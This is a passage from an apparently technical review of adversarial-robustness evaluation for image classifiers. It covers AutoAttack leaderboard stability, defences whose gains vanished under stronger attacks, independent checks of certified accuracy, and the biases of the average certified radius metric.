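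Figures already checked with AutoAttack have been much more stable. Of the 44 defences that appear in both the leaderboard's early version and the April 2026 copy, 42 have the same robust accuracy, one is 0.03 points higher, and only k-Winners-Take-All is lower. Some figures may be unchanged because nobody tried a stronger attack, particularly on models that later ones had overtaken.

Most of the stable results come from adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network from Madry et al. (2018), the paper that made the method popular, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in both versions. Later attacks have barely affected newer networks either. On CIFAR-100, an attack published in 2024 lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench.

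Large corrections still occur when developers add an unusual component to an adversarially trained network. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four such cases. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Added component | Dataset | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, strongest attack |
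|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In every case, the modified network appeared more robust than the original under AutoAttack but proved less robust under a more suitable attack. For the neural ODE, the attackers computed altered images on the original network and used them against the modified one. For MeanSparse, they replaced the added operation with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018.

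### Fewer independent checks of certificates

Certified accuracy has risen steadily, though more slowly at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the best certified accuracy was 51% in Li and colleagues' benchmark and 64.41% in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. At 8/255, a network published in 2020 already reached 32.24%, about three points below the best result in *CTBENCH*.

When Mao and colleagues retrained six methods in five settings, certified accuracy was higher than in the original papers in 26 of the 30 cases, and the largest drop was 0.79 percentage points. They attribute the gains to better tuning and to correcting errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using averages over a batch. One error was calculating these averages from only part of a batch. These faults made the networks worse but did not invalidate their certificates.

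Mao and colleagues trained new networks and certified them with MN-BaB, a verifier that Vechev helped to develop. Their results are a useful check on the methods, but they do not test the certificates in the original papers. Certified accuracy was below accuracy under attack in all 30 cases, as it should be. However, MN-BaB also supplied part of the attack, so a mistake in how it represents a network could have affected both figures.

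Outsiders have tested far fewer certified models than empirical defences. RobustBench concentrates on empirical defences and refers readers elsewhere for verified ones. Only one of the 99 entries in its main CIFAR-10 table, the network from 2020, is described as verifiably robust. That network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, just above its certified 32.24%, which is consistent with the certificates.

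Researchers who looked for errors found several, including the faults in GloRo's code, the false proofs in verification competitions and the invalid theorem behind input-dependent smoothing. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the apparent stability of certified figures comes from sound proofs and how much from a lack of testing. A stronger attack usually lowers an empirical figure and gives a new upper bound on robustness, whereas an error in a proof leaves every certificate that relies on it unsupported. The correct figure then remains unknown until someone repairs the method and runs it again.

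An outside check of certified accuracy can take fairly little effort. Anyone with the network and the list of certified images can attack those images at the stated radius, and every successful attack proves a certificate false. For smoothing, a few false certificates are consistent with the stated error rate. Murray's search at standard radii is one of the few checks of this kind, and it found no counterexamples for three unaltered networks.

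### Average certified radius

True certificates can still mislead readers about a model. Many papers on smoothing summarise their results as an average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted their own models and claimed the best results, and seven of these based the claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

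The average certified radius depends heavily on images that are already easy. If p is the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, the certified radius grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

A classifier that ignores its input can therefore score well. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ is 1. A constant classifier is right on half the images, with p = 1, and wrong on the rest. A second classifier has p = 0.9 on every image. With 100 noisy copies per image, the second classifier has the higher ACR, 0.756 to 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier leads, 0.913 to 0.909. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier reaches 1.90, while the second cannot exceed 1.28 with any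 number of copies.

Real training methods show the same bias in a milder form. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, training on noise alone gave an ACR of 0.534 and an accuracy of 51.5% on unaltered images. The method with the highest ACR, 0.844, had an accuracy of 42.0%. It certified more images at a radius of 2.0 (20.6% against 6.0%) but fewer at 0.25 (39.4% against 44.1%). The classifier trained on noise alone would therefore be the better choice for someone who expects only small changes.

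Sun and colleagues designed that highest-scoring method to demonstrate the problem. During training, it discards images that the network finds hard, samples easy ones more often, and searches for noise that makes the network fail on them. It had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement earlier methods had made over training with noise alone. Sun and colleagues accept that the earlier methods made real progress at large radii but recommend abandoning ACR.

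Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as the table of l2 results above does. This avoids the bias towards easy images, but no single classifier achieves the whole column. The CIFAR-10 figures at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 come from three networks with different noise levels, and the one that certifies 59.3% at 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0. They also recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, so that readers can calculate results for other sampling budgets.

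### Other misleading comparisons

Some papers report the share of images that receive a certificate, whether or not the answer is right, which is not interchangeable with the share that are both certified and correct. In the ImageNet tests of Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.06% of images at a radius of 0.14, but 56.08% were both certified and correct, so about a fifth of the certified answers were wrong.

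Certification is slow, so many researchers test only a sample of images. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing program takes 110 seconds per image and would need about two months on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so they used 500. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about one point for 10,000 images. A lead of 0.3 points on 500 images is a difference of one or two images.

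Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of approximately zero for their adversarially trained networks, but they base this on ten images, none of which were certified. If those ten were a random sample, the true share that the verifier could certify within the time limit might be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It is reasonable to conclude that such networks are hard to verify, but ten images are too few to establish that their certified accuracy is close to zero.

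Published comparisons can also exaggerate progress between methods, because researchers often copy older results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the older methods, even though the verifier, time limit and tuning may differ. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, plain IBP had 8.15% more certified errors than the best newer methods in published figures. The difference fell to 2.48% after Mao and colleagues tuned every method and used the same verifier throughout. They suspect that comparisons between smoothing methods have the same problem, because papers differ in network architectures, training procedures and noise distributions.
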